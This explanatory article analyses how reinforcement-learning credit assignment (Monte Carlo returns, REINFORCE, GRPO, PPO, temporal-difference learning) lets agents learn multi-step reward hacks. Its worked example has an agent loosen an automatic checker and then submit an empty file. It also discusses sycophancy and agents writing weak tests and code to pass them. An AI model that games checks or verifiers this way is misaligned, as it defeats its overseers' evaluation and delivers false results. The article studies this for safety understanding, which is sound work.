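# How Long-Horizon Credit Assignment Makes Setup-then-Exploit Strategies Learnable

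## Delayed reward and strategies that prepare an exploit

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score of its behaviour, called the reward. The reward often comes late. A chess program may get no reward until checkmate, dozens of moves after the one that decided the game, and the training method then has to work out which moves deserve credit.

Methods that can do this also make a certain kind of failure learnable. If the signal has a flaw, some behaviour may score highly without producing the result its designer wanted. Such behaviour is an exploit. Some exploits work only after an earlier action, called a setup action, that earns little or nothing by itself and may even lower the score. A setup action and the exploit it enables form a setup-then-exploit strategy if they earn a high score only in combination. A program can learn such a strategy only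 if the training method credits a late reward to an early action that looked worthless when the program took it.

### Agents, returns and values

The agent is the program that learns, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each time step $t$, the environment is in some state $s_t$ and the agent picks an action $a_t$. The agent then receives a reward $r_t = R(s_t, a_t)$, which is a single number, and the environment moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$, whose probability depends only on the current state and action. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) sets out this framework, called a Markov decision process. The survey gives each reward the same index as the action that earned it, while some textbooks number it one step later.

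An episode is one complete run, such as a game of chess or one attempt at a programming task. It is a sequence of states, actions and rewards, $s_0, a_0, r_0, s_1, a_1, r_1, \ldots, s_T, a_T, r_T$, where $T$ is the last step. The agent's policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. Training changes the policy but not the environment.

An action can affect rewards long after the one that immediately follows it, so the agent's objective is the return, the sum of rewards from a given step to the end of the episode:

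$$G_t = \sum_{j=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-t}\, r_j$$

Here $j$ runs over the steps from the present one to the last. The discount factor $\gamma$ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives four steps later adds $0.9^4$, or about 0.66, to the return. The same reward adds the full 1 if $\gamma = 1$. Researchers call an agent trained with $\gamma = 0$ myopic, because its return includes only the present reward $r_t$. The return can also be written as $G_t = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$, which is the present reward plus the discounted return from the next step.

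Chance in the environment and in the policy makes the return vary from one episode to the next. The value is its average. The value of a state under policy $\pi$ is

$$v^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid s_t = s\,]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ stands for the expected value when the agent acts by $\pi$. The value of an action, $q^\pi(s, a)$, is the average return when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. The superscript matters more than it may seem to. A state has no value by itself, only a value given what the agent will go on to do there, and the same opening action can be worth a great deal under one policy and nothing under another. Reward and value can also point in opposite directions. A sacrifice in chess loses a piece at once and may still have the highest value on the board.

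The goal of training is a policy with the highest possible expected return from the start of the episode, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[G_0]$.

### The credit assignment problem

Credit assignment means deciding how much each earlier action contributed to a later reward. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky (1961) posed the problem for a program that has won a game of chess after perhaps a million internal decisions, and asked whether each decision could receive a millionth of the credit. He answered that equal shares work only where the decisions are largely independent, and that systems assuming this independence are weak at solving problems.

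Minsky's example was a program by R. M. Friedberg that was supposed to learn to write other programs. It generated random sequences of 64 instructions for a very simple simulated computer and ran them on a small task, such as computing the logical AND of two bits. After each success, it made the individual instructions more likely to appear again in the same positions. The program solved some extremely simple problems, but it took about a thousand times longer than blind chance would have. Minsky blamed the way it assigned credit. He argued that an instruction is useful only in combination with certain others, so the credit for a working program belongs to functional groups of instructions, and rewarding them one at a time achieves little. A setup action and its exploit form a two-member group of this kind.

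Minsky's problem has since split into parts. Structural credit assignment concerns the insides of the learner, which in a modern neural network means working out which numerical parameters to adjust. Temporal credit assignment concerns decisions made over time. *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, Richard Sutton's 1984 doctoral thesis at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, explored a learning system for balancing a pole on a moving cart, where the only feedback is a failure signal when the pole falls or the cart hits the end of its track. One component of the system adjusted the control rule. A second learned from the rare failure signals to evaluate the situation from moment to moment, so that the control rule could also learn between failures.

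Pignatelli and colleagues define temporal credit assignment as learning, from limited experience, how much an action influences an outcome. They introduce it with a small decision problem in which the first action alone determines the outcome. Credit assignment is harder for setup-then-exploit strategies because the first action affects the outcome only if a particular later action follows, so its influence depends on the rest of the policy.

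### Observed reward and intended outcome

The formulas so far contain the observed reward $r$, which is whatever the training signal gives, but no term for the outcome the designer intended. That outcome matters only to the extent that the signal tracks it. In chess the reward and the intended outcome coincide, because the rules define winning. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, point out that the two can differ slightly even in the video game StarCraft, since people assume unwritten constraints such as a limit on how many actions per minute a player may take. The gap is wide for open-ended dialogue or an agent that operates a computer. Chatbots trained on human ratings can become sycophantic, telling users what they would like to hear, because raters reward agreeable answers as well as true ones.

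Reward hacking means getting high observed reward in a way the designer would reject if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues expect that when the reward signal differs from the designer's intention, the policies with the highest return will miss that intention somewhat, and will miss it by more as exploration and optimisation improve.

They divide reward hacking into two categories. In single-step reward hacking, the policy receives a high reward for an undesired action. The standard example is a sycophantic reply. In multi-step reward hacking, the policy earns a high return through an undesired strategy that extends over several steps, at least two of which are "jointly necessary but individually insufficient" for that return. In one of their test cases, an agent first writes weak tests for a piece of code and then writes code that passes them.

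According to Farquhar and colleagues, a step ends when a reward arrives or when the environment gives a response on which the policy could condition its next action. So a language model that writes several pages of reasoning and then an answer, receiving nothing back in between, has taken a single step, however elaborate its plan. If the model instead runs a command, reads the output and carries on, it has taken two.

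The wording also covers slightly more than the strategies at issue here. If an episode contains two unrelated hacks that each give a reward of 1, a return of 2 requires both, so the pair qualifies on a literal reading, even though an agent could learn each hack separately. In a setup-then-exploit strategy, the setup and the exploit together must increase the return by more than the sum of their separate effects.

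Farquhar and colleagues consider multi-step hacks much harder to detect than single-step ones, because there are more possible sequences of actions than single actions and an early step can undermine the evaluation of a later one. Their main concern is that reinforcement learning can find strategies that no human understands. Their example is Move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the grandmaster Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder and understood only after the game that it was brilliant. The observed reward in Go is exactly the intended outcome, so a baffling move with a high value could only be a good one. When the reward may be flawed, such a move could instead be the first half of an exploit, and they do not think people can generally tell which it is.

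A simple reinforcement learner that plays tic-tac-toe against a short-sighted opponent will learn to set traps several moves deep, without modeling the opponent or searching ahead. A trap is a setup action followed by a payoff. The learning rule is the same when the learner exploits a short-sighted reward function instead of an opponent.

### The five-step example

A small decision problem contains all of this and is simple enough to work through by hand. It has five steps, numbered 0 to 4, and the agent has a real choice at only two of them.

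At step 0 the agent chooses "work", which gives a reward of 0, or "set up", which gives −0.1. Steps 1 to 3 offer no choice and give a reward of 0; they only delay the consequences of the first decision. At step 4 the agent chooses "submit" or "exploit", and the episode ends. Submitting gives a reward of 1 after either first action, while exploiting gives 0 after "work" and 2 after "set up".

For example, the setup could be spending a little effort to loosen an automatic checker, and the exploit could be handing in an empty file, which the loosened checker scores at 2 and the intact one at 0. The designer wants an honest result, which "submit" delivers whichever action the agent took first. The state records the first choice throughout, so at step 4 the agent can tell whether the checker has been loosened.

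With $\gamma = 1$ the return of an episode is the plain sum of its rewards, and there are four possible episodes:

| Step 0 | Step 4 | Sum of rewards | Return | Intended outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| work | submit | 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 | 1 | yes |
| work | exploit | 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 | no |
| set up | submit | −0.1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 | 0.9 | yes |
| set up | exploit | −0.1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 2 | 1.9 | no |

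Honest work earns 1, the setup alone earns 0.9, the exploit alone earns 0, and the two together earn 1.9. Compared with honest work, the setup alone lowers the return by 0.1 and the exploit alone lowers it by 1. Adding these effects would predict a drop of 1.1, but the two together raise the return by 0.9.

Whether "set up" is a good first action depends on what the agent will do four steps later. Take an agent that always submits after "work", and let $p$ be the probability that it exploits after "set up". The value of "work" is then 1, and the value of "set up" is

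$$-0.1 + (1 - p)\cdot 1 + p \cdot 2 = 0.9 + p$$

"Set up" is the better choice only when $p$ exceeds 0.1. An agent that has learned to submit nearly every time has a $p$ close to zero, so the setup slightly lowers its expected reward. For an untrained agent that picks at random at both decisions, "set up" is worth 1.4 and "work" only 0.5, because a random last action ruins half of the honest episodes, so accurate value estimates would favour the setup from the start of its training. The same environment can therefore lead two learners to opposite choices, depending on their starting policies.

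A learner that made Friedberg's mistake here would credit the final action without regard to the first. Over many episodes from the random agent, "submit" would average 0.95 (the mean of 1 and 0.9) and "exploit" would also average 0.95 (the mean of 0 and 1.9), so the learner would have no reason to prefer either. It has to score the last action separately for each state to find that exploiting is better after a setup.

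To learn the strategy, an agent has to take "set up" and "exploit" in the same episode at least once, or otherwise get an estimate of their combined reward, which is 1.9 in the five-step example. The learning rule then has to reinforce both actions, including "set up", which gave an immediate reward of −0.1 four steps before the reward of 2. Tavakoli, in *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning*, treats these as two interdependent problems: exploration, which is finding useful experiences, and credit assignment, which is learning from them.

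## How Monte Carlo returns credit early actions

Monte Carlo learning is the most direct way to carry a late reward back to an early action. The agent plays an episode to its end, adds up the rewards from each action onwards, and treats that sum as a sample of the action's value. If the agent keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$, it changes each entry it has used by

$$Q(s_t, a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t, a_t) + \alpha\,\big(G_t - Q(s_t, a_t)\big)$$

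where the learning rate $\alpha$ is the fraction of the error that one episode corrects.

Suppose an agent in the five-step example, with $\alpha = 0.1$, $\gamma = 1$ and every estimate at zero, sets up and then exploits. The return from step 0 is 1.9, so its estimate for "set up" rises to 0.19, although the action's immediate reward was −0.1. An honest episode would raise the estimate for "work" to 0.1, so after one episode of each kind the agent rates "set up" higher. With $\gamma = 1$, the three idle steps in between do not reduce the credit for setting up, and neither would three hundred. If the agent had updated from the immediate reward alone, its estimate for "set up" would have fallen to −0.01.

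### The policy gradient

A language model has a policy $\pi_\theta$ with billions of adjustable parameters $\theta$ instead of a table of values. Training moves $\theta$ along the gradient $\nabla_\theta J$, the direction that raises the expected return $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[G_0]$. An agent can estimate this gradient from its own episodes.

Take $\gamma = 1$. The probability of an episode $\tau$ is the probability of its first state, multiplied by the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each next state:

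$$P_\theta(\tau) = P(s_0) \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The expected return is the sum of $P_\theta(\tau)\,G_0(\tau)$ over all possible episodes. Since $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$, its gradient is the average of $G_0 \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\tau)$. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the terms for the first state and the environment drop out because they do not contain $\theta$. This leaves

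$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, G_0 \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \Big]$$

Each term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the change in the parameters that would make action $a_t$ more likely in state $s_t$. The agent can compute it without a model of the environment.

Two refinements make the estimate less noisy without changing its average. Both rest on the fact that the action probabilities in a state always sum to 1, so $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ averages to zero over the policy's own choices. Multiplying it by any number fixed before the agent chose therefore adds nothing on average. The rewards that came before step $t$ are such a number, so the agent can drop them and use $G_t$, the reward-to-go. For the same reason it can subtract a baseline $b(s_t)$, which is any quantity that depends on the state alone:

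$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[ \sum_{t} \big(G_t - b(s_t)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \Big]$$

Ronald Williams published this family of methods in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. The usual baseline is the value of the state. Subtracting it from the return leaves, on average, the advantage of the action, $q^\pi(s,a) - v^\pi(s)$.

In the five-step example, let $h$ be the agent's preference for "set up" at step 0, so that the probability of setting up is $1/(1+e^{-h})$. If the agent starts by picking at random at both decisions, the value of its starting state is 0.95. Subtracting this baseline from each return gives +0.95 for a setup followed by an exploit, +0.05 for honest work, −0.05 for a setup followed by an honest submission, and −0.95 for an exploit without a setup. With a learning rate of 0.1, one episode with a setup and an exploit raises $h$ by $0.1 \times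 0.95 \times 0.5 = 0.0475$, which raises the probability of setting up from 0.5 to about 0.512. The same update also makes the final "exploit" more likely, as it would any other action the agent had chosen in that episode.

The update strengthens every action in an episode that earned a higher return than the baseline, including the setup, because the formula has no term for which action caused the reward. Unlike Friedberg's program, the policy gradient makes an action more likely in the state where the agent took it, so "exploit" becomes more likely after "set up" and the probabilities of both actions can increase together.

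### How often the policy must already exploit

A neural network uses the same parameters in both branches of the example, so if it learns to exploit after one first action, it can also start exploiting after the other. In the extreme case, the policy exploits with the same probability $e$ whichever action it took first. "Set up" is then worth $0.9 + e$, by the same sum as before, and "work" is worth $(1-e)\cdot 1 + e \cdot 0 = 1 - e$. The gap is $2e - 0.1$, which is positive only when $e$ exceeds 0.05. If $\sigma$ is the current probability of setting up, the expected gradient for the preference $h$ is $\sigma(1-\sigma)(2e - 0.1)$. When $e$ is below 0.05, training on average teaches the agent not to set up, although setting up and then exploiting earns nearly twice the reward of honest work. The earlier threshold was 0.1 because it assumed that the agent always submits after "work". Here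 the agent sometimes exploits after "work" and gets nothing, which lowers the threshold to 0.05.

The threshold can move during training. After a setup, exploiting earns a reward of 2 and submitting earns 1, so the update favours the exploit even when it discourages the setup. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $e = 0.02$, the expected gradient is −0.015 for the setup and +0.0098 for the exploit that follows it. If the agent keeps setting up often enough for the exploit to become common after a setup, setting up raises the expected return and training starts to favour it. If the agent stops setting up before then, it no longer visits the state where it could learn the exploit.

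### Noise and irrelevant actions

A single return can be far from these averages. In the example, the last reward takes one of two values that differ by 1, so the return after either first action has variance $e(1-e)$. With its policy held fixed, an agent would need $8e(1-e)/(2e-0.1)^2$ episodes with each first action before the gap between the two averages reached twice its standard error. The table gives this number.

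| Probability of exploiting, $e$ | Value of "set up" | Value of "work" | Gap | Episodes needed per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.98 | −0.06 | 44 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | no gap to find |
| 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.94 | +0.02 | 1,128 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | +0.10 | 72 |
| 0.50 | 1.40 | 0.50 | +0.90 | 3 |

Near the threshold the noise swamps the signal, and an agent that updates after every few episodes may drift either way by luck.

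Actions that don't affect reward add noise too. Suppose that at step 2 the agent also chose at random between two ways of formatting a note. A lucky episode would strengthen the chosen format as much as it strengthened the setup. Over many episodes, both formats would appear in good and bad episodes, so these changes would cancel on average. For the random agent, with the baseline of 0.95 and a learning rate of 0.1, one episode raises the preference for "set up" by 0.0225 on average, while the formatting preference takes a random step with a standard deviation of 0.034. If the agent adds up the steps from 100 episodes before it changes its policy, the preference for "set up" gains 2.25 on average and the formatting preference drifts by about 0.34. The average gain grows in proportion to the number of episodes, while the random drift grows only with its square root.

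Long episodes contain many more such choices, and in a neural network the noise from each one affects shared parameters. If the total reward always lies between 0 and 1, the variance of the gradient estimate from one episode is at most $CH$, where $H$ is the number of actions and $C$ bounds the average squared size of one $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ term. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound, which holds because each term averages to zero given everything before it, so the cross terms also average to zero and only the squared sizes add up. When rewards accumulate over the episode, the standard bound grows as $H^3$.

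Wei and colleagues also measured gradient noise in two simulated control tasks that give a reward only at the end of the episode: Pendulum, where the agent swings up a pendulum, and HalfCheetah, where it makes a two-legged figure run. Their noise scale is the variance of the gradient estimate divided by the squared length of its average. When the batch size (episodes per update) equals the noise scale, an unbiased estimate has an expected cosine similarity of about 0.71 with the true gradient. As the horizon grew from 5 to 200 actions, the noise scale rose from 13 to 533 in Pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah. These 41-fold and 28-fold increases are roughly in proportion to the 40-fold increase in horizon.

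### One reward for a whole trajectory

A language-model agent alternates between writing text, such as a command, and reading the output. Each token it writes (a word or part of a word) is an action, and the state is the text so far. The record of an attempt is called a trajectory, or rollout. At the end, a checking program called a verifier scores the result, often as pass or fail. *AgentOPSD* (2026), for example, describes training in which a verifier gives one binary reward to a trajectory of many turns. With no discounting and no other reward, the return is the same at every token.

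Two methods dominate this kind of training, and they differ mainly in the baseline. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) gets its baseline from a second network, the critic, which is trained to predict the return from each state. PPO also clips the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities, which limits how far one batch can move the policy. Developers can use purely Monte Carlo returns or blend the observed return with the critic's predictions for later states through generalised advantage estimation.

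*T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used the Monte Carlo setting to train a model with 122 billion parameters on command-line tasks that could take 300 or more tool calls. The entire reward was placed on the final token, so the critic had to predict the final score from the trajectory so far. Even in this setting, an accurate critic gives different tokens different credit. For the random agent in the five-step example, it would predict a total of 0.95 at the start and 1.4 after a setup. Subtracting these predictions from a final return of 1.9 would credit "set up" with 0.95 and "exploit" with 0.5.

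An inaccurate critic can be worse than no critic. In an early run, Yang and colleagues used a critic they had not pretrained, and the variance of its errors was at first almost 35 times the variance of the returns it was predicting. In 30 of the 58 training steps they logged, subtracting its predictions from the returns added noise.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without a critic. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same task and uses their average reward $\bar R$ as the baseline. The advantage of rollout $i$ is

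$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

where $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. In *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) this is the population standard deviation, which divides by $G$, and a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by $\sigma_R$.

Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage $A_i$, so the critical step and the filler around it receive equal credit. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove this for training with a single final reward and no discounting, and show that GRPO is then REINFORCE with a group average as its baseline. The derivation in *DRACO* (2026) shows that the advantage multiplies each token's gradient, so a positive advantage makes the token more likely in its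 context and a negative one makes it less likely. GRPO usually includes PPO's clipping as well, so the size of the update can vary from token to token, but *Self-Credit* (2026) cautions that this variation is unrelated to what each turn contributed.

The advantages in a group sum to zero, so GRPO gives net credit only to choices on which the rollouts differ. If all eight rollouts open with the same setup, their gradients for that setup cancel exactly. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, so tasks that the model always solves or always fails contribute nothing to training.

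### A group of eight with one exploit

Suppose eight rollouts attempt the same task, the five-step example. Seven work honestly and earn 1 each, and one sets up an exploit, uses it and earns 1.9. The mean is 1.1125, so the raw advantages are −0.1125 for each honest rollout and +0.7875 for the exploiting one. Dividing by the population standard deviation, about 0.298, gives −0.38 and +2.65. GRPO applies +2.65 to every token of the exploiting rollout, including the setup and everything else the model wrote.

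The figure of 2.65 does not depend on how much the exploit earned. A single outlier above an otherwise uniform group of $G$ gets $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is $\sqrt 7$ here. Exploits that earned 1.001, 1.9 or 100 would all get the same normalized advantage, unless the gain was so small that the constant in the denominator mattered. Wei and colleagues note a related problem, that dividing by the standard deviation can give too much weight to uninformative groups, especially with continuous rewards, where the spread can differ between groups by orders of magnitude. They therefore focused on Dr. GRPO in their control tasks. With Dr. GRPO, the exploit that earned 1.9 would keep its advantage of 0.7875, and the one that earned 1.001 would get less than 0.001.

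Dividing by the group's standard deviation can also discourage setups. If the eighth rollout sets up and then submits honestly, it earns 0.9 while the other seven earn 1, and its advantage is −2.65. A loss of 0.1 now counts as much as a gain of 0.9. When only one rollout in a group sets up and the other seven work honestly, the average update makes setting up more likely only if exploits follow more than half of the setups. Without the division, the advantages are +0.7875 and −0.0875, and the threshold is again one in ten. But the −2.65 also applies to the honest submission after the setup, which makes the exploit more likely the next time the agent reaches that state.

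With a pass-or-fail reward, an exploit earns the same reward as honest work, and so receives no credit, if all eight rollouts pass. If seven honest attempts fail and the eighth passes by exploiting the verifier, the advantages are again −0.38 for each failure and +2.65 for the exploit. Pass-or-fail rewards therefore reinforce exploits most on tasks that the model cannot yet do honestly.

### Uniform credit on long trajectories

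Uniform credit helps with learning a setup-then-exploit strategy because the setup turn gets as much credit as the exploiting turn, however many turns separate them. But the credit also carries noise from the rest of the trajectory, and trajectories have become very long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, gives a length of 200 to 800 tokens in one turn for a grade-school maths answer, and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens over 20 to 100 or more turns for a software-engineering task from the SWE-bench benchmark. If one wrong tool call at turn 3 makes the task fail, dozens of correct actions after it get the same penalty.

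Some of this credit is misdirected. If an agent reasons, calls a tool and then answers, GRPO strengthens the tool call whenever the answer is right, whether or not the call helped. *TACO* (2026) notes that correct early reasoning also loses probability when a later tool call spoils the answer. *PBSD* (2026) makes the same criticism for agents that search for information over many turns, where some turns contribute much more than others. In a strategy with two essential turns, training therefore makes both turns less likely when the agent sets up correctly but fumbles the exploit.

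Training can also become unstable. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) used GRPO with uniform credit to train models on the puzzles Sokoban and Sudoku and on a shopping task called WebShop. The runs often reached a useful policy and then lost it. The paper's explanation is that reasoning tokens dominate the update, although a few action decisions mostly determine the result. In *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026), high gradient variance made the gradient suddenly surge in size, and training then collapsed, even though the runs subtracted a baseline.

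Rare actions make the noise worse, according to *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), because the logarithm in the policy gradient gives them disproportionately large gradients. In the five-step example, if the agent sets up only 1% of the time, the update to the preference $h$ has a factor of 0.99 for a sampled setup and 0.01 for a sampled "work". A single high-reward episode therefore gives a strong push to any rare action that preceded the reward, whether or not the action contributed to it.

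Zhang also describes an "echo trap" reported in work on RAGEN, a 2025 system for training agents over several turns. With sparse feedback at the end of each episode, RAGEN's agents settled into repetitive, safe behaviour. Zhang treats this as evidence of one failure mode and rejects any general rule that noise grows by a fixed multiple with the horizon, since the variance also depends on the baseline and on how the gradients of different actions are related. The bound that Wei and colleagues use is an upper limit, so it is consistent with Zhang's point.

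Mishra and colleagues go further and call GRPO inherently a single-turn method. GRPO subtracts the value of the starting state from the total reward, so in a task with rewards along the way, the credit for a late action includes rewards that arrived before it. This error biases the estimated advantage, and they describe the bias as growing with each turn. But the error depends only on what happened before the agent acted, so by the baseline argument it adds noise to the policy gradient without shifting its average. Because the gradient is unbiased, the method can still learn a distant setup if it has enough episodes.

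Evidence from language-model training supports the same conclusion. Wei and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on terminal tasks of up to 64 turns, comparing GRPO with two versions of PPO at equal batch sizes. PPO led by up to 5.9 percentage points with batches of 128 and 512 trajectories, but the methods were within 0.6 points of each other at 2,048. On short maths problems, with a different model, GRPO matched one version of PPO at a batch of 1,024 and the other at 256. The terminal comparison used one training run per setting, and the two domains differ in many ways besides length. The control tasks isolate the effect of the horizon better. In Pendulum, GRPO overtook the version of PPO that relied most on its critic at a batch of 4 episodes when the horizon was 5, at 256 when it was 25, and at 65,536 when it was 200.

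Yang and colleagues faced the problem of sparse reward at a larger scale. One batch of their rollouts used hundreds of hours of computing in isolated test environments, but the pass-or-fail reward gave only one bit per trajectory. Their first run with that reward raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, from 43.8% to 47.2%, but never reached the 49.4% of a version trained only on examples. A later run reached 64.0%, but it changed the reward, the training tasks, the starting model and the critic all at once, so it is unclear how much of the first run's shortfall came from the sparse reward.

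## How temporal-difference learning passes value backwards

Monte Carlo learning waits for the end of the episode, but temporal-difference (TD) learning updates its estimates after every step. It starts from the identity $G_t = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$ and puts the learner's current estimate in place of the part that has not happened yet. For the values of states, the update is

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\big(r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big)$$

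The quantity in the large brackets is the TD error, $\delta_t$. It measures how much the learner's expectation changed over one step, including the reward received. Using an estimate of a later state's value in the learning target is called bootstrapping. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that this allows learning from incomplete episodes. Pignatelli and colleagues describe the averaged form of this update as an operator that moves the estimates closer to the true values each time the learner applies it.

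A late reward first changes the value estimate for the step where it arrived, then the estimate for the step before that, and so on back to the setup.

### SARSA and Q-learning

To choose actions, an agent needs estimates of $Q(s,a)$, and there are two common ways to bootstrap them. SARSA uses the estimate for the action that the agent actually takes next. Q-learning uses the highest estimate among all the actions available next:

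$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\big(r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a') - Q(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

In the five-step example, an agent that rarely exploits learns to avoid the setup under a Monte Carlo average or SARSA. Q-learning takes the maximum over the next actions, so it values the setup by the best action it makes available. Once the estimate for "exploit" after a setup exceeds the estimate for "submit", the estimate for "set up" moves towards $-0.1 + 2 = 1.9$, even if the agent still submits nearly every time. With a learning rate of 0.1 and estimates that start at zero, seven exploits after a setup are always enough to put "exploit" ahead, because they raise its estimate to 1.04 and the estimate for "submit" can never exceed 1.

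The agent still has to try the exploit those few times, but the setup can start to look worthwhile before the agent exploits regularly.

### The five-step example, one episode at a time

Suppose the agent repeats the same successful episode, a setup followed by an exploit, with $\alpha = 0.1$, $\gamma = 1$ and every estimate starting at zero. It updates the estimates in order, from step 0 to step 4. SARSA and Q-learning give the same estimates in this case.

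| Episode | "Set up" (step 0) | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | "Exploit" (step 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2000 |
| 2 | −0.0190 | 0 | 0 | 0.0200 | 0.3800 |
| 3 | −0.0271 | 0 | 0.0020 | 0.0560 | 0.5420 |
| 4 | −0.0344 | 0.0002 | 0.0074 | 0.1046 | 0.6878 |
| 5 | −0.0409 | 0.0009 | 0.0171 | 0.1629 | 0.8190 |

In the first episode, the reward of 2 raises only the estimate for the last action, step 4. In the second, the higher estimate for step 4 raises the estimate for step 3, and the effect moves back one step per episode after that. Each step's first increase is a tenth of the next step's estimate, so when the reward first affects "set up", in the fifth episode, it adds $2 \times 0.1^5 = 0.00002$. The negative reward for setting up lowers that estimate directly in every episode, to about −0.041 by the fifth. A Monte Carlo learner would have raised the estimate to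 0.78 by then.

If the repetitions continue, the TD estimate for "set up" turns positive in the 21st episode and passes half of its true value of 0.95 in the 48th. The Monte Carlo estimate passes half of that value in the seventh.

An agent that always picks the action with the highest estimate would not get that far. After one successful episode, it rates "set up" at −0.01 and the untried "work" at 0, so it chooses "work". Even if it explored enough to repeat the successful and honest episodes equally often, it would need 25 of each before "set up" had the higher estimate. One-step TD learning is therefore biased at first against any setup with an immediate penalty, because the penalty affects the estimate long before the later reward does.

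Updating in reverse order would bring the reward back to "set up" within the first episode, but the amount would still be 0.00002.

### Looking further ahead

The learner can also wait for several rewards before it bootstraps. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the n-step return as

$$G_{t:t+n} = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \cdots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n})$$

With $n = 1$, the $n$-step target is the ordinary TD target. With $n = 5$, it covers all five steps of the example and equals the Monte Carlo return. With $n = 2$, the late reward first reaches "set up" in the third episode and adds 0.002, a hundred times as much as with $n = 1$.

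A learner can average over all values of $n$ instead of choosing one, giving the n-step return a weight of $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{n-1}$. The parameter $\lambda$ (lambda) runs from 0, which is one-step TD, to 1, which is Monte Carlo. Eligibility traces achieve nearly the same result without waiting for later rewards. Each state-action pair has a trace, a number that rises to 1 when the agent visits the pair and is then multiplied by $\gamma\lambda$ at each step. The learner uses each TD error to change every estimate by $\alpha$ times the error times that pair's trace.

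With $\lambda = 0.9$, the trace for "set up" has shrunk to $0.9^4 = 0.656$ by the time the reward of 2 arrives from the exploit. The first episode therefore changes the estimate for "set up" by $0.1 \times (-0.1) + 0.1 \times 0.656 \times 2$, which is about +0.121. One-step TD changed it by −0.01 and Monte Carlo by +0.19.

Traces are harder to combine with Q-learning, because the rewards that follow an exploratory action are not evidence about the best policy. Watkins's Q(λ) resets all traces to zero after any action that the agent did not rate highest. If the agent tries an exploit while exploring, the trace therefore passes no credit to the setup. Until the agent rates the exploit highest, the reward can reach the setup only through the value estimates.

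Policy-gradient training uses the same idea to estimate advantages. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) introduced the standard method, which adds up the critic's later TD errors with shrinking weights:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the advantage is a single TD error. At $\lambda = 1$ the critic's intermediate predictions cancel, which leaves the observed return minus the prediction for the current state, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes. Setting $\lambda$ below 1 biases the estimate only if the critic is wrong, and the kind of error matters for setups. Suppose the agent that picks at random at both decisions sets up and then exploits in one episode. An accurate critic predicts 0.95 at the start and 1.5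 once the checker is loose. A critic that does not distinguish a loose checker from an intact one predicts 1 in both states. The table gives the advantage each critic would assign to "set up".

| $\lambda$ | Accurate critic | Critic that cannot see the loosened checker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With the accurate critic, the setup gets positive credit immediately for any $\lambda$, because the critic's prediction rises as soon as the checker is loose. With the other critic, the setup's credit comes only from the exploit's TD error, which $\lambda$ reduces at every step in between. If the critic cannot detect a setup's effects, the agent can still learn the setup from whole-episode returns, but one-step TD learning would train the agent to avoid it.

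*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 0.95 as a common starting value for $\lambda$. At that value, a TD error keeps 81% of its weight over four steps and 0.6% over a hundred. If each token a language model writes is a step, a hundred steps cover only a few lines, so credit for its early setups would depend almost entirely on the critic. In simulated control tasks, *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017) found that $\lambda = 0.97$ gave faster early learning, while values nearer 1 gave better final performance.

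### Joining separate episodes

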